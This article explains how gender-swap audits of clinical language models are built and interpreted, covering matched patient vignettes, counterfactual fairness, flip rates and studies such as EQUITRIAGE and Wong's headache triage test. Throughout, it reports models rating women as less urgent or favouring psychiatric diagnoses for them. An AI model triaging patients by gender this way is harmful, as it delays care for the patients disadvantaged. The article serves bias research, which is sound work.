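# Gender-swap audits of large language models in clinical decision support: how matched pairs are built and what flip rates can show

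## What is a gender-swap audit of a clinical language model?

A gender-swap audit tests whether a large language model gives different medical answers about the same patient when the patient is described as a woman or as a man. The auditor prepares two descriptions with identical clinical details but different genders, submits each one separately and compares the answers. Repeating this over hundreds or thousands of pairs measures how much the model's advice depends on the patient's stated gender.

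*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of how language models rank the urgency of emergency patients, includes the full text of one of its pairs. The first version describes Keisha, a 59-year-old female with abdominal pain and tachypnea (fast breathing). Her heart rate is 78, her blood pressure 211/10, her breathing rate 46 a minute, her oxygen saturation 97% and her temperature 98.8°F. She reports a pain level of 8 and no medications. The second version describes DeShawn, a 59-year-old male, and the rest of the text is identical. The lower blood pressure reading of 10 is hardly credible beside an upper reading of 211 and is probably an error in the record or in the printing, but it matters little here because it appears in both versions.

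The model receives Keisha's description with an instruction to act as an experienced triage nurse and choose a level of urgency from 1 to 5. It receives DeShawn's description in a separate request. If the model puts Keisha at level 3 and DeShawn at level 2, the pair is a flip, and the auditor also records that the woman was rated less urgent. From these counts, the auditor calculates the flip rate, which is the share of pairs that flip, and the F/M ratio, which shows whether the flips disfavor one gender. The auditor can see that the two answers disagree without knowing the right level for this patient, but can't tell from the disagreement which answer was wrong.

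### Triage, vignettes, and the words "sex" and "gender"

Clinical decision support is software that offers a clinician a suggestion about a patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a test to order or a level of urgency, and leaves the decision to the clinician. Language models are attractive for this work because they can read ordinary medical prose. Several hospitals were already running pilots when Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) carried out one of the first systematic tests, in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. A gender-swap audit examines only the model's suggestion, before a clinician accepts or overrules it.

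Triage is the sorting of patients on arrival so that the sickest are seen first. The dominant triage scale in the United States is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent) and reflects both how ill the patient seems and how many resources the visit is likely to need. A woman who gets a *higher* number than her male counterpart has therefore been rated less urgent. Of the 407,428 adult emergency stays from which Young and Matthews drew their cases, 53.6% were level 3, 33.5% were level 2, and only 0.2% were level 5. A small shift in judgement between levels 2 and 3 can therefore affect a great many patients, and the ESI handbook explicitly allows for the nurse's overall impression of the patient when choosing between them.

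A model has only a vignette to go on, which is a short written description of a patient that a researcher gives to a model or a clinician for a decision. The vignettes in this audit are 30 to 300 words long and contain the main complaint, the vital signs, some history and the medications. They leave out how the patient looks, whether she can walk, how hard she is working to breathe, and what the ambulance crew or a relative says. Young and Matthews therefore state that their audit evaluates the assignment of ESI levels from text, which they distinguish from triage itself.

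Sex usually refers to biology and gender to social and cultural identity. Audits mostly speak of gender because, as Zack and colleagues explain, when a vignette calls a patient "female", we can't tell whether the model is drawing on biological facts about women or on the word's cultural and psychosocial associations. Medical databases don't resolve this. The Boston records behind *EQUITRIAGE* store "female" or "male" in a field labelled "gender", regardless of which meaning the hospital clerk intended. An auditor changes the gender marker, meaning the words that state the patient's gender, such as "female", "he" or "her", and usually a made-up first name as well. "Sex" is the better word where anatomy matters, as with pregnancy or prostate disease. Nearly all of these audits use only two categories, though *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz,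 2024) added a gender-neutral version of each case.

### Counterfactual fairness

The idea behind the swap has a formal statement. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person when it would stay the same in a counterfactual world, meaning an imagined one in which that very person belonged to a different demographic group. As a formula, in slightly shortened notation:

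$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid x, a)$$

Here a is the actual value of the protected attribute, the patient's gender, and a′ is any other value it could take. Ŷ is the model's answer, and y is one possible answer, such as ESI level 3. The letter x stands for the other observed facts about the patient, and U for unobserved background factors. The subscript a′ on Ŷ means that the attribute is set to a′ and the consequences follow. The conditions after the vertical bar are the same on both sides because both sides concern the same actual patient. For Keisha, the left side is the probability that the model answers y about her as she is, and the right side is the probability that it would answer y had she been a man. These probabilities must be equal for every y.

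Kusner and colleagues insist on the individual level since a decision rule could treat half of the people in a population much worse because of their gender and the other half much better, leaving an average effect of zero. An auditor who compared only the average urgency assigned to women and men would miss this, but could detect it by comparing answers pair by pair.

A gender swap is a narrower test than the definition, although Young and Matthews describe their pairs as following it. The definition holds constant only what does not causally depend on the attribute, so anything the attribute affects may change. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Suppose that aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and that members of a certain race also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. If an insurer prices by colour alone, changing the customer's race on the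 form while leaving the car red does not change the price, so the insurer passes a swap test. It still fails the definition, because in the counterfactual world the customer might well have bought a blue car.

Medicine plausibly has an equivalent of the red cars, though this is an inference from that example and neither group of researchers claims it. If earlier doctors took a woman's chest pain less seriously, she may arrive with a shorter list of heart medications than a man with the same disease. A swap gives the man the same short list, so it can't detect any disadvantage that reaches her through the list. It isolates the direct effect of the gender words, taking the medical record as it stands.

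The formula compares probabilities, but a flip is a difference between two single answers. A model whose answers vary a little at random could therefore satisfy the formula exactly and still produce flips.

### Why the test suits a model better than a clinician

When a nurse scores a woman in the emergency department, nobody can observe the score the nurse would have given her if she were a man. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* that researchers can make this comparison with a language model by submitting both the female and male versions of the case.

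Showing both versions to a person works much less well than showing them to a model. A nurse who has just read about Keisha will recognise DeShawn's unusual blood pressure, and may repeat her first answer for consistency or guess what the experiment is about. Researchers can instead show each clinician one version and compare the groups. This can reveal that clinicians as a group treat the two patients differently, but it cannot identify any individual clinician who would have changed her answer. A model carries nothing over between separate requests, provided that the surrounding software does not pass the first conversation along. Researchers can also run the test on a model thousands of times in an afternoon.

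McCalla and colleagues conclude that when the two members of a pair get different diagnoses, the demographic change caused the difference, and that the design cannot show why the model responded to it. The second conclusion is right, but the first is a little too strong for any single pair because it assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same text. Language models do not always do so, even on settings meant to remove randomness.

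### From job applications to language models

Researchers were using this design to study hiring discrimination before language models existed. They send employers CVs with equivalent qualifications under different names and count the replies. Kusner and colleagues discuss experiments that randomise the names on job applications, and interpret them as interventions on one aspect of race, the reader's perception of it. The same interpretation fits the clinical swap, because the auditor changes the sex that the text conveys to its reader, not the patient's actual sex.

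Some early audits of language models reused vignettes that medical researchers had written to test clinicians. Zack and colleagues took a case that Daugherty and colleagues had used to test cardiologists for gender bias in ordering heart tests. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to rate the importance of each test from 1 to 10. GPT-4 gave a stress test (an examination of the heart under exertion) a score of 8 or more in 115 of 200 runs with a female patient (58%) and 141 of 200 with a male patient (71%). The cardiologists in the original study had shown no significant gender difference on the stress test. Their bias appeared on angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, which they more often rated highly useful for men. GPT-4 rated angiography as moderately important for both genders, with a slightly higher average for men (5.29 against 5.02). GPT-4 therefore leaned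 toward men, as the cardiologists had, but with a different pattern across the two tests. All 400 stress-test ratings come from a single vignette, so they are weak evidence of how GPT-4 would have treated other patients.

The same researchers also tested GPT-4 on 19 teaching cases, changing only gender and race and running each prompt 25 times. Its ranking of the correct diagnosis differed significantly by gender in four of the 19. In a case of breathlessness from a blood clot in the lung, GPT-4 ranked panic and anxiety disorder higher for women than for men, at an average rank of 7.5 against 8.6. No demographic group did consistently worse across all the cases.

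Zack and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in a different way, by asking it to invent patients with a given disease, and it exaggerated real differences in which groups get which diseases. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated that test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two later models that reason before answering. The share of women among the invented patients was off by more than 20 percentage points for 10 of 18 conditions with o3-mini, and for 12 each with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4. This is evidence of stereotyping, but only a swap tests whether a model would treat a given woman differently from a given man.

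Benkirane and colleagues made male, female and neutral versions of difficult published cases, leaving out pregnancy and women's health, and scored the models on multiple-choice answers. When they varied gender alone, accuracy on the male and female versions stayed within two percentage points of accuracy on the neutral ones for all three models they compared. This is only partly reassuring, because accuracy stays the same if as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, however many change. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* swapped gender in the real notes of 50 heart patients and collected 10,000 responses from GPT-4o, 100 for each version of each note.

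Audits grew much larger in April 2025, when Omar and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's announcement, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, gave each case 32 different patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. That is about six outputs per model for each version of a case. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* notes that gender was among the details they varied. The contrast between women and men was only one of many, though, and the prominent findings concerned other comparisons. Models more often sent patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment, and more often recommended advanced imaging for patients with high incomes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that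 these patterns held across all nine models.

### Why emergency care

Audits single out gender because of how emergency departments have treated women. Young and Matthews review studies in which women with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, wait longer for evaluation and get less thorough diagnostic work than men. Vaccarino and colleagues found in 1999 that women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack died in hospital more than twice as often as men of the same age, a gap that narrowed with age and was no longer significant after 74. A later study of 598,911 heart attack admissions found that women received less aggressive treatment than men of the same race, and a review by Samulowitz and colleagues describes clinicians attributing women's pain to psychological causes more often than men's. These studies don't isolate the judgement of triage staff, because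 the women and men in them may also differ in symptoms and other illnesses. Researchers in Bordeaux have tried to get round this problem by using a language model to look for bias in human triage. The evidence makes it reasonable to worry about software that learns from what clinicians write, though it doesn't settle which way a model will lean. McCalla and colleagues decline to predict a direction because models may reproduce, weaken or reverse the human pattern.

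Young and Matthews gave 9,346 matched pairs to five models: Google's Gemini-3-Flash, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral-Small-3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano. The clinical details come from de-identified records of emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. Young and Matthews invented only the first names and, in one member of each pair, the gender.

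## How is a matched pair of patient descriptions built?

A matched pair starts with a believable patient. *EQUITRIAGE* takes its patients from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of about 425,000 visits to a Boston emergency department. Young and Matthews kept adults with a valid ESI level and a recorded complaint. They removed 6,155 visits in which the patient left before anyone assessed them. They also removed 4,577 obstetric visits, because changing the gender of a pregnant patient makes little clinical sense.

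A simple random sample of the remaining stays would contain few of the patients who interest an auditor most, since only 8.0% of the stays involve chest pain and only 5.9% are ESI level 1. Young and Matthews therefore aimed for an even spread over the five ESI levels and over eight groups of complaints: chest pain, abdominal pain, psychiatric, trauma, respiratory, neurological, other pain and general medical. The spread is only roughly even. Level 1 patients make up 16.8% of the sample instead of 20%, and level 5 patients could not have filled a fifth of the 9,368 vignettes because the whole cohort has only about 800 of them. An overall flip rate is therefore an average over a mix of patients that the auditors chose. Young and Matthews acknowledge that predicting what would happen in a real emergency department would require reweighting the results to that department's own mix.

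They sorted the complaints by searching for keywords in the short text that staff type at triage. For example, "angina" puts a patient in the chest pain group and "stroke" in the neurological one. The groups overlap because "weakness" is a keyword for both neurological and general medical complaints, and a patient with two complaints can match two lists. This may be why 41 visits appear in the sample twice. Leaving out the duplicates changed no flip rate at one decimal place and changed the F/M ratios by at most 0.02.

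Each visit then goes into a template, a fixed text with a slot for each kind of detail in Keisha's description. The original version uses the patient's own details, except for the name, which is invented, and the age of anyone over 89, which the database records as 91. Young and Matthews checked that every vignette had a complaint, a heart rate and a blood pressure.

### Why the names are invented, and what they bring with them

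MIMIC-IV contains no names. The hospital shares its records under the Safe Harbor rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which requires it to remove names and other identifiers first.

An auditor could leave out names and write "a 59-year-old female". One argument for including names is that an explicit gender label may produce a guarded answer where a name would not. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, a later audit, point out that developers train models to respond carefully to protected attributes such as race and sex. Names also convey much of this information in real medical notes. *EQUITRIAGE* changes the name and the gender label together, so its main comparison doesn't show which of the two caused a flip.

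The names come from eight pools, one for each gender in four racial groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). Young and Matthews chose 20 first names for each pool that people would recognise as typical of the group, using frequency data from the Social Security Administration and the Census Bureau. The race in the patient's record determines the pool. Keisha's name comes from the pool for Black women, so her male counterpart, DeShawn, gets his from the pool for Black men.

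Keeping race constant matters because the template has no slot for race, so the name is the only direct hint of it. If Keisha became Greg, the pair would compare a Black woman with a White man, and a flip could be due to race, gender or both. Patients whose recorded race is "other" or "unknown" (7.4% of the cohort) have no name pool of their own, so their names presumably come from one of the four pools.

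Two names that match on race can still differ in other ways. For example, the names in the pools aren't matched to the patient's year of birth. American parents used the name Keisha mainly from the 1970s, so it is an unlikely name for a woman who was 59 when she visited the hospital between 2011 and 2019. The vignette states her age, so the model doesn't have to infer it from her name. But if the woman's name in a pair is typical of a younger generation than the man's, the swap changes slightly more than gender. First names can also suggest social class, religion or a family's recent immigration.

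Using many names dilutes these quirks, because each name in a pool of 20 accounts for only about a twentieth of its group's pairs. With one name per group, an auditor could not separate the effect of being a woman from the effect of being called Keisha. Young and Matthews raise this problem in the pain audit, where they used two names per group. They also cite a study of 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and colleagues, in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. The choice of cue affected the size and even the direction of the apparent bias, so a result obtained with one set of names depends partly on those names.

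### Complaints that only one sex can have

After removing the obstetric visits, Young and Matthews still had 22 vignettes with complaints related to pregnancy or to the testicles, ovaries, prostate or cervix. They left these unpaired, so the 9,368 original vignettes yield 9,346 pairs. The 22 unpaired vignettes count toward the models' accuracy but not toward the flip rates.

That is about 0.2% of the sample, and it probably understates the problem. The exclusion concerns complaints, but the vignettes also list medications, which the swap leaves unchanged. A 25-year-old woman with a broken wrist who takes a contraceptive pill becomes a 25-year-old man who takes one, and a man's finasteride, a drug for an enlarged prostate, ends up on a woman's list. A model might answer differently because the record looks wrong, or because it suggests a transgender patient, and neither is the effect the auditor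 set out to measure. That such pairs remained in the sample is an inference from how Young and Matthews describe the exclusion, but contraceptive pills are common enough that these pairs could easily outnumber the 22.

A more thorough filter searches the whole text. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in comparing five language models with practising physicians. Both had to decide whether a patient could manage at home, whether they should come in to be seen, and whether they needed a test or a referral. The researchers searched each case for a long list of words, such as "pregnant", "uterus", "testosterone" and "hysterectomy", and excluded any case with a match from the gender tests. They swapped the gender in 166 of 195 posts from a medical forum on Reddit, but in only 59 of 100 cancer cases.

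The long list also causes errors. It includes "ultrasound", "thyroid" and "period", so a literal search can exclude a man sent for an ultrasound for suspected gallstones, or anyone who has been coughing "for a period of three weeks". "Cervical" is listed because of the cervix, but it also describes the bones of the neck. The search also misses cases it should exclude. "Prostate" does not match "prostatic", and the list contains hardly any drug names, so a case that mentions finasteride would be kept. Excluding a usable case loses a little data, but keeping an impossible one can add a false flip, so it makes sense to exclude too much and then ask a clinician to read a sample of the remaining cases.

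### Template, word list or language model

A template is the most exact way to make the swap. The patient's gender has its own slot, so a program only has to change what fills it. Free-text slots are the weak point because they can also reveal gender. For example, a nurse may have typed "wife says he is confused" as part of the complaint. When Young and Matthews prepared versions with no gender, they included a step that replaced leftover pronouns with "they", which suggests that they expected to find some.

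Exam questions and patients' own messages are continuous prose, with gender words scattered through them. One way to swap these words is to use a list of substitutions. In *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral*, Ahmed and Sadka did this on 1,272 questions from the US medical licensing exam, exchanging pairs such as "male" and "female" or "he" and "she". The method is fast and anyone can reproduce it exactly, but a one-for-one list will get some uses of "her" wrong, because it should become "his" in "her pain" and "him" in "the doctor examined her". A poorly written program will also find "male" inside "female", or turn every "he" into "she" and then every "she" back into "he".

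Their program skipped 143 questions that lacked the phrase "year-old" and swapped the gender in the other 1,129. It also made one version of each with a different race and another with a different age. Automated checks confirmed that the files were intact, that every question had its three variants and that the number of the correct option had not changed. The last check compares only the stored option number, so it would pass even if the swap had made the answer medically wrong. That could well happen, because the exam covers obstetrics and gynaecology and the procedure includes no step for removing sex-linked questions. In a manual check, which is more informative, more than 95% of the variants kept their meaning and their correct answer, leaving up to about 170 of the 3,387 that could be faulty.

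Ahmed and Sadka found that gender had little effect on Mistral 7B-Instruct, a small open model. It answered 42.7% of the original questions correctly and 40.2% of the gender-swapped ones, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.219). The two figures aren't fully comparable because the first includes the 143 questions that have no swapped version.

The third option is to have a language model rewrite the text. It can usually tell whether "her" should become "his" or "him" because it takes the whole sentence into account. In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 medical questions in which physicians had marked the shortest phrases that decide the case, such as "prolonged labor". They instructed Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, to swap the gender while keeping the markers and changing no medical facts. Another program produced a version with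 "they" and "them". The researchers then created more variants by deleting the marked phrases one at a time, which brought each of the three sets (original, swapped and neutral) to about 23,000 texts.

Ghosh and colleagues describe their change as one of pronouns only, but their instructions to Llama also cover titles and nouns such as "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl". This is more or less necessary, because changing only the pronouns would give "a 45-year-old man" who becomes "she" in the next sentence. But the instructions do not restrict the swap to the patient. One question is about a newborn boy whose 26-year-old mother delivered him after a long labour. Taken literally, the instructions would change the mother into a man who has given birth. Llama may well have left her gender unchanged, but anyone building matched pairs should decide such cases in advance and tell the model whose gender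 to change.

Ghosh and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's written reasoning on the original and gender-swapped questions, using a score for how close two texts are in meaning, on which 1 means practically the same. The average score was 0.844, and the least similar 5% of pairs scored below about 0.73. Pairs near that cutoff usually differed in which finding GPT-4.1 treated as decisive and in the order of its arguments. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is mostly stable, with a minority of unstable cases. They give no score for the same question submitted twice, so it is hard to say how much gender has to do with either result. The average also can't show whether either gender did worse, because the original questions include both men and women.

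Gourabathina and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite the patient descriptions. Their instructions cover forms that a short word list could miss, such as "28F", a Reddit user's shorthand for a 28-year-old woman. The instructions also include a worked example and require GPT-4o to leave all other medical content exactly as written. The study has 1,875 gender-swapped cases, compared with the 100 that Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues released earlier in *The MedPerturb Dataset*.

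In this study, accuracy means agreement with the majority of three physicians who had read the original case. When the researchers swapped or removed the gender, the physicians' accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any of the three decisions. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 3.3 for MedGemma-27B and 3.4 for GPT-4o, but 10.4 for Qwen2.5-32B and 15.0 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that the models are more sensitive to gender than physicians are.

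The largest drops in accuracy may have a cause other than gender. DeepSeek's accuracy on whether the patient should come in fell from 82.8% to 59.6% after the gender swap. It also fell to 59.5% when GPT-4o removed the gender, to 61.8% when GPT-4o made the patient sound more emotional, and to 59.0% when it made the patient sound less certain. It would be odd for four such different edits to lower accuracy by almost the same amount. Perhaps something common to all of GPT-4o's rewrites caused the drops, though Gourabathina and colleagues do not suggest this, and the changes of tone involved a different mix of cases. Having GPT-4o rewrite the same cases without changing the gender or tone would test this explanation. A template avoids the problem, which is a good reason to use one wherever the records allow it.

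### Checking the pairs

A program can compare the two descriptions in a pair word by word and list every difference. For Keisha and DeShawn, the list has two entries, the name and the gender. A person needs to check any difference that is not a name or a gender word. If the descriptions are rewritten prose, the builder can also swap the gender back and check whether the result matches the original.

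An example from *MEDEQUALQA* suggests what can happen without this check. GPT-4.1 is given the case of a three-year-old with a cough and wheezing. When the child is a girl, it recommends an inhaled asthma drug. In the "they" version, it recommends examining the airway for an inhaled object because the chest X-ray shows an abnormality on one side. But its answer about the girl describes the X-ray as "not shown, but presumably relevant". Ghosh and colleagues present the difference as an effect of changing the pronouns. It seems more likely that the X-ray finding was missing from one of the two texts, perhaps because that text was one of the variants with a deleted phrase. A word-level comparison would have shown whether the finding was in both texts.

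The next check is for leftover gender words. A "her" in the male version is either a mistake or a reference to somebody else, and software can't always distinguish the two. The auditor also has to decide whether to swap "wife" and "husband". If "his wife called the ambulance" becomes "her wife called the ambulance", the patient's apparent sexual orientation changes too, and Omar and colleagues found that models treat patients labelled LGBTQIA+ differently. Changing "wife" to "husband" alters a second person's gender, but that is probably the smaller disturbance, and the instructions in *Sense and Sensitivity* call for it.

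The same instructions exchange "mother" and "father", which is correct for "a mother of two" but not for a family history. Doctors commonly treat a mother's heart attack before the age of 65 as a sign of inherited risk, but a father's only before 55. If the swap turns a mother's heart attack at 60 into a father's, it changes the patient's medical risk as well as their gender.

Implausible combinations are harder to find automatically. The builder can search the medication lists and surgical histories for drugs and operations that are almost exclusive to one sex, but some oddities will remain. For example, one of the Reddit posts comes from a woman who is 5'3" and weighs 200 pounds, and her male counterpart is an unusually short man. Such a man could exist, so the pair can stay, but a set with many such pairs would contain men who are less typical than the women.

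For that reason, the builder should swap in both directions, from women to men and from men to women, and record which version is the original. *EQUITRIAGE* includes both directions because each vignette starts from the gender in the patient's record. If an auditor used only women's records, every odd-looking text would be a man's. A model that rated odd-looking patients as less urgent would then seem biased against men, even if it ignored gender. With both directions, the auditor can calculate results separately for patients who were originally women and those who were originally men. A real gender effect should disadvantage the same gender in both groups, whereas a reaction to odd-looking records would disadvantage men in the first group and women in the second.

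## Why are the clinical details held fixed, and when should sex change the answer?

Women and men who arrive at an emergency department differ, on average, in their complaints, past illnesses and medications. An auditor who compared a model's ratings of real women with its ratings of real men would measure the model's response to gender and to these other differences together. Young and Matthews avoid this problem by pairing each woman with a man who has the same complaint, vital signs, history and medications.

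A raw comparison can mislead in both directions. In an invented example, two hospitals each use a model to rate 100 women and 100 men with chest pain. Hospital A's model ignores gender. It puts everyone with known heart disease at ESI level 2 and everyone else at level 3. Hospital B's model applies the same rule, except that it puts half of the women with known heart disease at level 3.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
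|---|---|---|
| Women with known heart disease | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Men with known heart disease | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Women rated level 2 | 40% | 30% |
| Men rated level 2 | 60% | 30% |
| Pairs that flip after a gender swap | 0 of 200 | 45 of 200 |

Swapping the patient's gender shows that hospital B's model is biased and hospital A's is fair, the opposite of what the raw figures suggest. At hospital B, 30 of the 60 women with heart disease move up to level 2 when the text describes them as men, and 15 of the 30 men with heart disease drop to level 3 when it describes them as women. In all 45 flips, the female version is rated less urgent.

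Real data raise the same difficulty. ReachMD's *Sex Differences in Acute Chest Pain Care in a US ED Cohort* (2026) summarises a study of 40,979 adults with chest pain at 25 emergency departments. Women had less cardiac testing than men but were also less likely to die or have a heart attack in the next 30 days. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients, a modest gap in testing remained, which could reflect bias or some difference that nobody recorded. A matched pair needs no such adjustment because the auditor wrote both descriptions.

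### When the right answer depends on sex

Counting every flip as a fault assumes that two descriptions with the same clinical details should get the same answer, which is usually but not always reasonable. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that research on fair algorithms has mostly aimed for equal treatment, although some questions have different correct answers for different groups. For example, the military draft in the United States applies only to men. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that existing methods of reducing bias can backfire where the groups do differ.

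*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may be able to recognise a relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. Models did better when the researchers had them identify the difference before making the decision. A flip rate of zero is not always ideal, since a model could reach it by ignoring sex where sex matters.

The same test result can mean different things in women and men. Doctors diagnose heart attacks partly by measuring troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Healthy women have less of it than healthy men. In the trial reported in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*, the upper limit of normal was 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men, so a reading of 25 would be abnormal for a woman but normal for a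 man.

*Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (Mills, Newby and colleagues, 2026), the current guidance written for four international heart organisations, keeps separate limits for women and men because a shared limit would miss heart muscle injury in women. However, in the trial, separate limits picked up five times as many additional women as men, but patients' outcomes did not improve. *Clinical implications of sex-specific upper reference limits for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I* (Bima, 2025) found that a single limit was about equally accurate for both sexes, and that separate limits changed the diagnosis of only 0.4% of patients.

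Even under this guidance, sex does not matter at every step. Mills and colleagues point out that the rapid tests for deciding who can safely leave the emergency department use the same troponin cut-offs for women and men, because they are meant to sort patients by risk, not to make the final diagnosis.

Sex should sometimes change how a model interprets an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. One sign of a blocked artery is a raised segment of the trace. In two of the chest leads, Mills and colleagues require a rise of at least 1.5 mm in women, 2 mm in men aged 40 or over and 2.5 mm in younger men. If a vignette gave a new rise of 1.8 mm in those two leads and no others, the woman would meet the criterion for a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment, but the man would not. A model that rated her more urgent would be following the guidance,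 but an audit would record a flip. This can't happen with the template in *EQUITRIAGE*, which has no slot for ECGs or blood tests.

Guidance on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, has recently moved the other way. Doctors use a score to help decide which patients need blood-thinning drugs, with points for risk factors such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The older version, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, adds a point for being female. In its 2024 guideline, the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) proposed dropping that point. The ESC reasons that female sex modifies stroke risk depending on age and is not a risk factor in itself. It adds that the point complicates practice and leaves out people who are non-binary or transgender.

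The change affects the score more than the treatment. A woman with high blood pressure and diabetes scores 3 on the older version, and a man with the same conditions scores 2. But both qualify for treatment under US guidance, which recommends it from 3 points for women and from 2 for men, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Management of Atrial Fibrillation*. On the new European score, both have 2 points and still qualify. If an auditor gave a model this pair, the correct answers would differ for the older score but not for whether to prescribe the drug.

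The United States has not followed Europe. According to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), quality-of-care measures are still based on the 2023 American guideline. The review *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* argues for keeping sex in the score because women with the condition have more strokes than men, even after allowing for other risk factors, and because doctors undertreat them. An auditor testing questions like this one has to decide which guidance to treat as correct.

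### One headache, three models

Sex can also change how likely a disease is, which is harder to handle than a test limit that differs by sex. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension is raised pressure inside the skull with no tumour, blood clot or other cause that doctors can find. It causes headaches and can permanently damage sight. *Sex, metabolism and social disadvantage in idiopathic intracranial hypertension*, a review, reports that women make up 85% to 91% of patients. In one Minnesota county, doctors diagnosed it each year in 3.3 per 100,000 women and 0.3 per 100,000 men.

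In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models a description of symptoms that fit this disease. The patient describes two weeks of constant headache that painkillers don't relieve, with blurred vision, nausea on most mornings and spots before the eyes. The last sentence of the description gives the patient's age and says "man" or "woman", with no name. Wong used three ages, plus a version that gave an age of 38 and no gender. Each model answered each version 30 times, for 630 answers in all. The models had to name a diagnosis and choose the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. The table shows how often they chose the emergency room.

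| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Claude recommended the emergency room for the 25-year-old man in 29 of 30 runs and for the 25-year-old woman in 2. No model treated the man and woman differently at 65. Wong attributes the gap to what he calls diagnostic substitution, in which a model diagnoses a young woman with IIH and then treats her case as less urgent. The age pattern fits this explanation because IIH mostly affects women of childbearing age. Gemini's diagnoses also fit, since it named IIH in all 30 runs for the 38-year-old woman, in only 8 for the man of the same age, and in none for either patient at 65.

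The other two models fit less well. Claude named IIH in every run at age 25, for both the man and the woman. Wong points instead to a possible tumour or other mass, which Claude also listed for the man in 29 runs. GPT-5.4-mini named IIH for the 25-year-old woman in 20 runs and for the man in 16, yet it sent her to the emergency room twice and him 20 times. Four fewer IIH diagnoses can't explain 18 more referrals. Only 14 of the man's runs lacked an IIH diagnosis, so at least six of his referrals came with one. Gender therefore seems to affect how urgently this model refers patients in some other way as well, although Wong does not draw that conclusion. One way to check is to state the same diagnosis in both versions and see whether the gap remains.

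A model can defensibly name idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) more often for a young woman than for a matched man. *Neuroimaging outcomes in suspected papilledema* (Knoche, Guelsoy and colleagues, 2026) reports on emergency patients in Berlin. Papilledema is swelling of the optic nerve at the back of the eye, caused by raised pressure in the skull. Of the 124 patients who had it, 80 had IIH, and 80% of those were women. The other 44 had causes such as tumours, blood clots and a build-up of fluid in the brain, and 48% of those were women. These rounded percentages imply that about a quarter of the women with papilledema and six in ten of the men had a cause other than IIH.

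A much lower urgency for the woman is harder to defend, because a one-in-four chance of a tumour, a clot or something similar is still high. Knoche and colleagues conclude that symptoms alone can't show who needs a scan, and suggest an MRI within 24 to 48 hours for stable patients. The consensus guideline *Idiopathic intracranial hypertension* (Mollan, Davies and colleagues, 2018) calls for brain imaging within 24 hours for anyone with papilledema. Sex matters later, when men and other atypical patients need a deeper search for hidden causes. Doctors can diagnose IIH only after a scan has ruled out the alternatives, so a model that lowers the urgency because the symptoms suggest IIH delays the scan needed for that diagnosis.

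A model can change the diagnosis without lowering the urgency. For the 38-year-old woman, Claude named IIH in 26 of 30 runs and recommended the emergency room in all 30.

Some clinicians let the likely diagnosis affect how urgently they evaluate a patient. *Etiology of Papilledema in Patients in the Eye Clinic Setting* found that 87% of patients with papilledema of unknown cause had idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), and argues that IIH usually needs less urgent evaluation unless sight is at risk. Wong's patient has not had an eye examination, so nobody knows whether there is papilledema, and a prompt appointment might be reasonable for a woman or a man. The option "doctor's appointment" could mean this afternoon or next month, and Wong reports that many of these answers for women recommended an urgent evaluation. No clinician checked which referral rate was right. If the emergency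 room is the correct answer, Gemini also gave the wrong answer for young men in most runs.

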